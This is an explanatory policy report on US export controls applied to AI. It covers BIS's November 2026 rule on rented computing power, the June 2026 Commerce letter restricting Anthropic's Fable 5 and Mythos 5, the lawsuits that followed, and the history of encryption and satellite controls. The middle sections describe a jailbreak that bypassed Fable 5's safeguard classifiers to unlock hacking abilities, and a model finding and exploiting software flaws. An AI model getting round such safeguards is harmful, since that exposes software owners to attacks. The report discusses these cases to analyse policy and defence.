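BIS dealt with this in three advisory opinions on cloud computing. In 2009 it advised that a company renting out computing power was outside the EAR because it was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". In 2011 it added that such a company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign staff just because customers kept controlled data on its servers. A 2014 opinion took a similar view of software that customers use online without downloading.

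None of the three was about AI, but the reasoning fits an API closely because the model stays on the developer's servers. For the same reason, Rozenshtein doubts that using a model remotely is an export. The model's answers can still be controlled technology.

Congress has considered closing the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS control a foreign person's remote use of a controlled item. The bill's supporters mainly had AI chips in mind, but Congress has described its purpose as restricting foreign adversaries' remote access to "technologies, including AI chips". That wording is broad enough that the final law might also cover models, if BIS put them back on the list.

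The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate has not. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirmed in mid-November that it had not become law. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters will have to reintroduce it if the Senate has not acted by then.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

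BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. In November 2026 it went ahead without it.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Partly for that reason, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of these chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The new interim final rule, which took effect immediately on 19 November, restricts the chips according to who gets computing power from them. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

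A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is considered to be from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there.

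The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. A data centre crosses the threshold when it provides restricted companies with 758 of these chips, or 223 of Nvidia's newer B300s.

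Suppose a data-centre operator in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. That comes to about 7.9 million TPP and needs no licence. If the company rents another 300, the total rises to about 12.7 million, and the operator needs a licence even though it bought the chips long ago, because BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. Splitting the order between two sites does not avoid the licence requirement if the sites are networked to share work, since BIS adds their capacity together.

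To show that it did not know of a prohibited use, a supplier has to find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Computing power used only to run commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt. Separately, chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary and the supplier reports the shipment.

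The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's target as remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule does not control access to AI models. A person in Shanghai who uses an American model through an API is not renting chips, and the rule does not require the developer to get a licence to serve that person.

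However, the rule does affect some companies that make or run models. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a licence is also required when a data centre's customer uses the computing power to train models for companies from restricted countries, or to supply models to them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same interpretation. If a Singaporean firm rented 1,000 H100s in Japan to train a model for a Chinese bank, the rule would apply. An American developer that served a large number of Chinese businesses from a data centre abroad might also cross the threshold.

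It could avoid the problem by serving them from the United States. The rule covers only chips that have left the country, so it also does not stop a Chinese company from renting thousands of chips in Virginia. That is a strange result for a rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it arises because the underlying law was written to control exports.

BIS may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale points out that the agency is now regulating a service it had previously described as outside the EAR, and that it had earlier backed a bill to obtain this authority. BIS can answer that the chips are exported goods and that it has always been able to restrict what people do with them. That argument would be much weaker as a basis for controlling API access, because a model on an American server has not been exported.

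BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal. A rule from October 2023 barred exports of advanced chips "for" companies based in China, and BIS now interprets that to cover chips in other countries if a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. It wants companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers such claims about past deals contestable, since companies could reasonably have relied on the cloud opinions and on BIS's silence.

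### Controls outside the United States

Most American allies base their dual-use lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on common lists and enforce them through their own laws. SIPRI explains that these lists cover software that an entry describes or that was specially designed or modified for a listed item. They cover technology only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm almost never meets that test, even when the finished military model does. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt.

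Countries apply these tests differently, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another. Many countries can also stop an unlisted AI system from going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, or to military users in a country under a UN arms embargo. SIPRI suggests adding entries for specific sensitive systems such as facial recognition. It warns that controlling every widely useful model would seriously disrupt trade and AI development.

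The Wassenaar Arrangement is unlikely to add frontier models to its control list because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Governments have increasingly added newer technologies to their own lists instead, as Britain did with quantum computers in 2024.

China put some AI technology on its export-control list well before the United States tried to do the same. In August 2020 it restricted exports of speech-recognition technology and of algorithms that recommend content to individual users. Washington was then trying to force TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and the new restriction meant that the owner would need Beijing's permission to include the recommendation algorithm in a sale.

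## What happened when the United States restricted two AI models in June 2026?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a private letter restricting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than reviving the Commerce Department's unenforced control on model weights. He withdrew the restriction eighteen days later. No court ruled on the letter, so it remains uncertain whether the department had the power to send it.

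### From release to return

Anthropic's first Mythos model, released in April, could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks without human help. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for the public, so it gave the model to twelve American technology and finance companies under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that about forty more US software companies joined them, and that the government later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas.

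On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 was available to everyone. Much of Fable 5's extra protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a less capable model, Opus 4.8, would answer those requests instead, along with some about biology.

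Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

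The next day the administration gave Anthropic ninety minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 10 p.m. both models were offline for all users, including Americans, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality.

According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter required a licence to send either model out of the United States, move it between foreign countries, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

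Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls.

Lutnick lifted some of the restrictions on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

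On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, which ended the licence requirement for both ordinary and deemed exports. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for the US organisations approved on 26 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes continuing talks with the government about readmitting the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Neither model needed an export licence any more, so the remaining restrictions on Mythos 5 rested on an understanding between the company and the government.

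Anthropic also promised the government early access to new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended earlier cooperation, but an order about access by foreigners had also become a way to negotiate how an American company releases its models at home. Lutnick had cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" when he relaxed the controls on 26 June.

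### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who still advised it on technology, gave the fullest public statement of the government's side in a post on 13 June. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports his account. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. He wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem.

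Sacks said all this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account from a political ally of the officials involved.

Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws, all previously known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It said it had given the same tasks to other models to find out whether this was unusual. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

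This comparison is the best public evidence available, and it suggests that Amazon's examples did not show abilities unique to Mythos. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The results cannot show what someone using the same bypass would have found in other software, which is presumably what worried the government.

Amodei was accused of refusing to fix the flaw, but his refusal on 12 June was, in practice, mostly a refusal to take the model down while Anthropic worked on a repair. Ninety minutes was enough time to decide to switch off a model but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier. Anthropic had a new classifier ready by the end of the month, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests.

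Press accounts at the time said officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer can currently offer that, as Anthropic had said when it launched Fable. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of behaviour, from "universal" ones, which unlock a wide range, and says nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable. The government lifted the controls after a fix that works almost all the time, so it either dropped its demand for perfect guardrails or had never fully demanded them.

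Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, sees two tests behind the disagreement. The first is whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic relied on this test when it pointed to GPT-5.5. The second is only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second test, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. This argument is strong for model weights, which a thief can keep. It is weaker for a model on Anthropic's servers, because the company can cut off access later, although it cannot undo attacks that have already happened.

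The bypass may not have been the only reason for the letter. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about fifty organisations to the approved Glasswing list, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. One source told Semafor that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak. A source close to the company said that it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company several weeks earlier, when the government asked.

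The China concern, if real, would explain why the letter covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. The jailbreak alone does not explain this, because Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable and the public never had access to Mythos 5.

### Which powers did Commerce use?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

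Commerce has regularly sent is-informed letters to stop American chip suppliers from selling to particular Chinese customers, and a public rule often follows, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

Whether the two provisions were enough depends on what was being exported, and to whom. The order combined transactions that have little in common:

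| Recipient | What they receive | Is it an export under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works with the weights | The weights | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A data centre abroad that stores a copy | The weights | Yes, if the weights are subject to the EAR |
| A foreign national in the United States who uses Fable 5 | Answers | Doubtful, unless the answers are themselves controlled |
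| A customer abroad who uses Fable 5 | Answers | Doubtful for the same reason |

**Is a model "technology"?** Under the law, technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights fit this definition reasonably well, and BIS had classed them as technology in its 2025 rule. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026), Commerce had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify in the letter the items that these models were supposedly necessary to develop, produce or use.

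Rozenshtein calls the legal framework "facially plausible" and thinks it applies most clearly to the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, which takes the opposing side, accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology. Commerce therefore had its strongest legal case for restricting Anthropic's own foreign staff, yet that restriction was among the first it lifted for Mythos 5. As a result, from 26 to 30 June, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could work on Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards.

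**Is a reply over an API a "release"?** Suppose a Brazilian student in Boston asks Fable to correct an essay. This is a deemed export only if Anthropic releases technology or source code to her. She sees her corrected essay but learns nothing about the weights or how Anthropic built the model. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release. BIS's three opinions on cloud computing lead to the same conclusion.

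If the student goes home to Brazil, the legal question becomes whether Anthropic sends the model out of the United States. Anthropic sends only her paragraphs.

Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights through "distillation", which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training a second model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But Harvard Law Review points to compiled software, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Because distillation takes so many queries, it would also be a much better reason to limit suspiciously heavy users than to ban the student.

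The essay suggests that Anthropic could also have claimed an exemption for widely disseminated software. This seems less convincing, because the exemption protects material that the public can obtain and pass on freely, and Fable's users never obtained the model. But the argument does create a difficulty for Commerce, since insisting that hundreds of millions of users received Fable makes it look more like something already published.

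**Are the answers themselves exports?** Rozenshtein suggests another argument Commerce could make, which is that some of Fable's answers might themselves be technology if they contain information necessary for controlled cyberattack tools. This avoids the problem of "release", because the user clearly receives the answer. To justify shutting out the student with her essay, though, Commerce would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters were so unreliable that only a ban on all foreign use could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners. The order's legality would then depend on facts that Sacks and Anthropic dispute.

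Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted two named models without mentioning particular kinds of answer or any controlled item they might help someone make. The user also has, at most, potential access to an answer that the model has not yet written. The theory's breadth is another problem, because if the chance of a controlled answer were enough to justify banning foreign users, Commerce could probably ban them from every model that the Law Reform Institute tested.

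Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, so it is unclear whether it can support a licence requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls such a requirement "without precedent", though it finds some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence, given what Fable and Mythos can reportedly do. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

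Commerce's best defence of a worldwide licence requirement is probably the risk of diversion, a term Lutnick used in both of his later letters. A customer in Germany could pass Fable's answers to someone in Beijing, or be a front for them, and Anthropic could not verify who its customers were. The company had reported in November 2025 that spies had used its products under false pretences. But customers anywhere can divert almost anything, and if that possibility alone justified a worldwide licence, it would hardly matter which countries the regulation names.

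Other legal routes also had problems. The 2025 export-control entry for model weights would not have shut down Fable, because it did not restrict API access. Mayer Brown suggests the temporary 0Y521 category, but BIS would have had to publish technical criteria that applied to every developer. The Treasury's sanctions powers already restrict some cloud services for Russia. However, those powers rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

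The letter also raised a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". That seems right about the controls on using Fable, which mattered most to the public. Commerce had a poor argument for those controls, though it had a respectable one for controlling the weights.

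### The challenges that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the directive and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. It is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the directive aside, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

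According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both the Export Control Reform Act and the emergency-powers statute. This choice of argument mattered because the Act shields Commerce from the ordinary kind of suit against a federal agency. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials. The court never ruled on these arguments. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the filing, and Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims.

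Its experience would probably be typical. A customer can lose weeks of work before a judge hears the case, and the government can end the case by withdrawing the letter, which leaves Commerce free to send another.

Two Democratic members of Congress, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, listed twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked whether other models had the same capability and whether officials had tested them to the same standard, what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before it treats something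 as an emerging technology.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but is-informed letters do not necessarily go to them, as S&P Global (2026) reported. That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle the members' question about section 4817, which has its own process.

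Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile unless CAISI changed its mind or was mainly worried about something other than the safeguards.

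A presidential order of 2 June invites developers to share their models before release. Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next company declined. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution. OpenAI may already have been acting on that knowledge. On 26 June, at the government's request and without an export-control letter, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

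### Was it retaliation?

Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court when the letter arrived. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". On 27 February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. These designations had to be challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington.

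In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith is not an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the Pentagon's technical case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote it after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging, and he assumed that Anthropic kept a back door into its deployed models, a claim the government later abandoned. Michael also said in October that export controls could rein in AI companies.

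The appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on 25 September, two to one. The statute in that case, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic does manipulate Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives are irrelevant. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that "manipulate", listed alongside sabotage, must mean something hostile or deceptive. Otherwise, she warned, the government could blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction the government dislikes.

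The differing statutes explain why the courts reached different results on the designations, but they do not fully explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the appeals court found no causal link between the company's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public warnings about AI and broke with it only over the contract. Lin was also judging a wider set of actions, including the president's order to agencies across the government.

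Neither court ruled on the export controls, and the evidence that they were also retaliation is mostly circumstantial. Hegseth celebrated the June letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. But Sacks denied any connection, the complaint about Fable began with one of Anthropic's own investors, and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon has kept defending its designation. Officials also got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, though by gentler means. The June letter looks more like a hasty response to a real security concern than a repeat of the February announcement, although the earlier quarrel may well have made officials more willing to use coercion. Commerce could have greatly reduced suspicion of retaliation by explaining why it singled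 out Anthropic.

FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that Lin mentioned Mythos in her ruling. She noted that the government was discussing sensitive work on the model with Anthropic, which made little sense if it really feared sabotage by the company.

The Washington decision could matter more to the next developer that receives an export-control letter. The appeals court accepted that the government may act first and hear the company afterwards when the national security need is urgent. A developer that sued in Washington, as Legion did, and complained that it had no warning would have to overcome that reasoning.

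On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Unless the court rehears the case and changes the result, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under one statute, even though a judge has struck down its designation under the other.

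## Did arms-style controls work on encryption and satellites?

The June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted eighteen days, too short to show what export controls on AI would do over several years. Controls on encryption and satellites lasted much longer. The United States treated encryption software as a munition until 1996 and commercial satellites as munitions from 1999 to 2014. Both technologies had large civilian markets, as AI does, and the government eventually relaxed both sets of controls.

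### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments and armies had the best methods largely to themselves until 1976. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. By the 1990s, software companies wanted to build strong encryption into email, web browsers and payment systems.

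The US government kept encryption software on the US Munitions List (USML) because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. It refused most applications to export products with keys longer than 40 bits, though it was more lenient with financial software (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). Exporting encryption tools required a licence, but anyone could send an encrypted message abroad.

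A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same computer would need more than two years for a 56-bit key and about 10²² years for a 128-bit key. A 40-bit product could therefore keep out casual snoops but not an intelligence agency. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 networked workstations.

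Large companies such as Microsoft and Lotus made a version of their products with strong encryption for Americans and a weak "export-grade" version for everyone else. Many smaller companies could not afford to make two versions, so they sold the weak one at home too, and the export rules left some American customers less secure.

The controls did little to stop people who sought out strong encryption. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. People uploaded it only to American sites, but copies soon reached foreign users. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over possible export violations, then closed the case without charging him. By then PGP was in use around the world. His company later legally exported PGP's source code in printed books, which the rules exempted, and volunteers in Europe scanned more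 than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program.

### Why the government gave way

In November 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the USML to the Commerce Department's list. Companies could export stronger products if they agreed to "key recovery", which would let the authorities obtain a customer's key. Industry, privacy groups and the European Commission opposed this. In 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of almost any strength to almost any non-government customer. It also lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting publicly available source code.

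Foreign competition was one reason for the retreat. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies, in nearly 70 countries, that made or distributed encryption products. On average the foreign products were about as good as American ones. A majority of the House, 258 members, also sponsored a bill to lift most of the restrictions.

Industry's estimates of its losses are much weaker evidence. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would cost between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. Nobody could check this forecast, because the government lifted most of the controls less than two years later.

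The export controls did not keep strong encryption from a criminal or foreign ministry that went looking for it. They probably did delay its spread among ordinary users abroad, who mostly used whatever came with their browser, and officials wanted that delay. Kehl and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 to oppose the FBI's new campaign for access to encrypted phones, therefore go beyond their evidence in regarding the whole policy as a failure. The count of 500 companies measures what people could get, which may differ greatly from what they used. The agencies that benefited from the delay have not published an account of how much useful intelligence it produced, so the amount is unknown.

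The delay also left a security flaw that nobody noticed until 2015. A browser and a website negotiate which kind of encryption to use when they connect. Many websites had kept the export-grade option so that they could work with 1990s browsers limited to weak encryption, and engineers never removed it. In March 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could interfere with the negotiation and force some browsers to accept a 512-bit RSA key. (RSA keys have to be much longer than ordinary ones, because an attacker breaks them by factoring a number instead of trying every key.) Computers could by then break such a key in hours, which exposed passwords sent to hundreds of thousands of websites or more. The researchers called the attack FREAK, and in May others found a similar one called Logjam. Engineers share the blame for leaving the option on for fifteen years, but it would not have existed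 without the export rules.

### Is code speech?

Phil Karn, an engineer, was one of three Americans who challenged the encryption controls in court. In 1994 he asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* and a disk of the source code printed in it. The department allowed the book but not the disk. On appeal, the U.S. Department of State (1995) confirmed that the disk was a defense article. Karn's web page about the dispute, *The Applied Cryptography Case*, mocked the implication that foreigners could not type in the code from the book.

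Karn lost *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge Charles Richey dismissed Karn's claims under the statute. He treated the code as speech but upheld the restriction because the government was trying to limit the spread of a working tool, not to suppress the ideas in it.

Daniel Bernstein's legal challenge was more successful. As a doctoral student he had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and the State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. In December 1996, Judge Marilyn Patel of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the licence requirement was an unlawful "prior restraint", meaning that official permission is needed before speaking. The government had just moved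 control of encryption exports to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein challenged the new rules as well and won again.

In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with Patel by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code as mathematicians use equations, to state an idea precisely. She also objected that officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, that they could delay a decision indefinitely by referring it to the President, and that applicants could not appeal to a court.

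In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened because the government relaxed its rules first. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 Patel ruled that he no longer had standing to sue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

The third challenger was Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back for a decision under the relaxed rules, and Junger settled,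 as he explains in LinuxSecurity's *the bernstein cryptography case is dismissed*.

These cases give AI developers less protection than their reputation suggests. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where most of the large developers are, but its opinion is no longer law. *Junger* binds courts in only four states. Both opinions also concern source code, which people write and read. The Ninth Circuit expressly left open whether object code, the ones and zeros a computer executes, gets the same protection. Model weights look more like object code, since people don't learn ideas by reading the numbers.

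A developer of open-weight models could reply that researchers publish weights to share results and let others study them. It could also repeat Fletcher's procedural complaints, because Commerce officials still have wide discretion and companies still have little access to the courts. A developer of closed models would find this harder to argue, since it does not want to publish its weights.

The standard in *Junger* might have helped Anthropic in June. Anthropic claims that less capable models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. If so, the government would have struggled to show that restricting Fable reduced the danger. But the government withdrew its order before a judge could rule, much as it had changed the encryption rules before the Ninth Circuit could rehear *Bernstein*.

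### Satellites

In the early and mid-1990s, the government moved commercial communications satellites from the USML to the Commerce Department's list. American manufacturers were then using cheap Chinese rockets to launch some of their satellites. In February 1996, a Long March rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral crashed seconds after take-off. Loral led a review of the accident, and the review's findings reached China without a State Department licence. Another American manufacturer, Hughes, had helped investigate an earlier Chinese launch failure.

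Both cases alarmed Congress because rockets and ballistic missiles have much in common, and in 1998 it passed a law that put all commercial satellites back on the USML from March 1999. In May 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox published its conclusion that the two companies had helped China make its rockets more reliable. Loral later settled the government's charges for $20 million, part of it for improving its own compliance, and Boeing and Hughes settled for $32 million.

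ITAR then applied to whole satellites and nearly all their parts. An American manufacturer needed approval before discussing a design with a customer in France. The controls also applied to foreign products containing American parts, so a European company needed US government permission to send a satellite to a Chinese launch site if the satellite contained even one controlled American component.

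European manufacturers responded by designing out American components. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite, and several flew on Chinese rockets, including one for the Paris-based operator Eutelsat in 2011. In 2013 the American company Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million to settle charges that it had exported controlled electronics without the right licences. Some of these parts had ended up in the supposedly ITAR-free satellites, and Thales Alenia then abandoned the product. European companies had trouble replacing every specialised American chip in their satellites.

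### How much business did ITAR cost?

Critics of the satellite controls usually cite the fall in American market share. According to the Satellite Industry Association, a trade body, American companies earned a little over 60 per cent of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in the years just before the 1999 change and a little over 40 per cent in the years after it.

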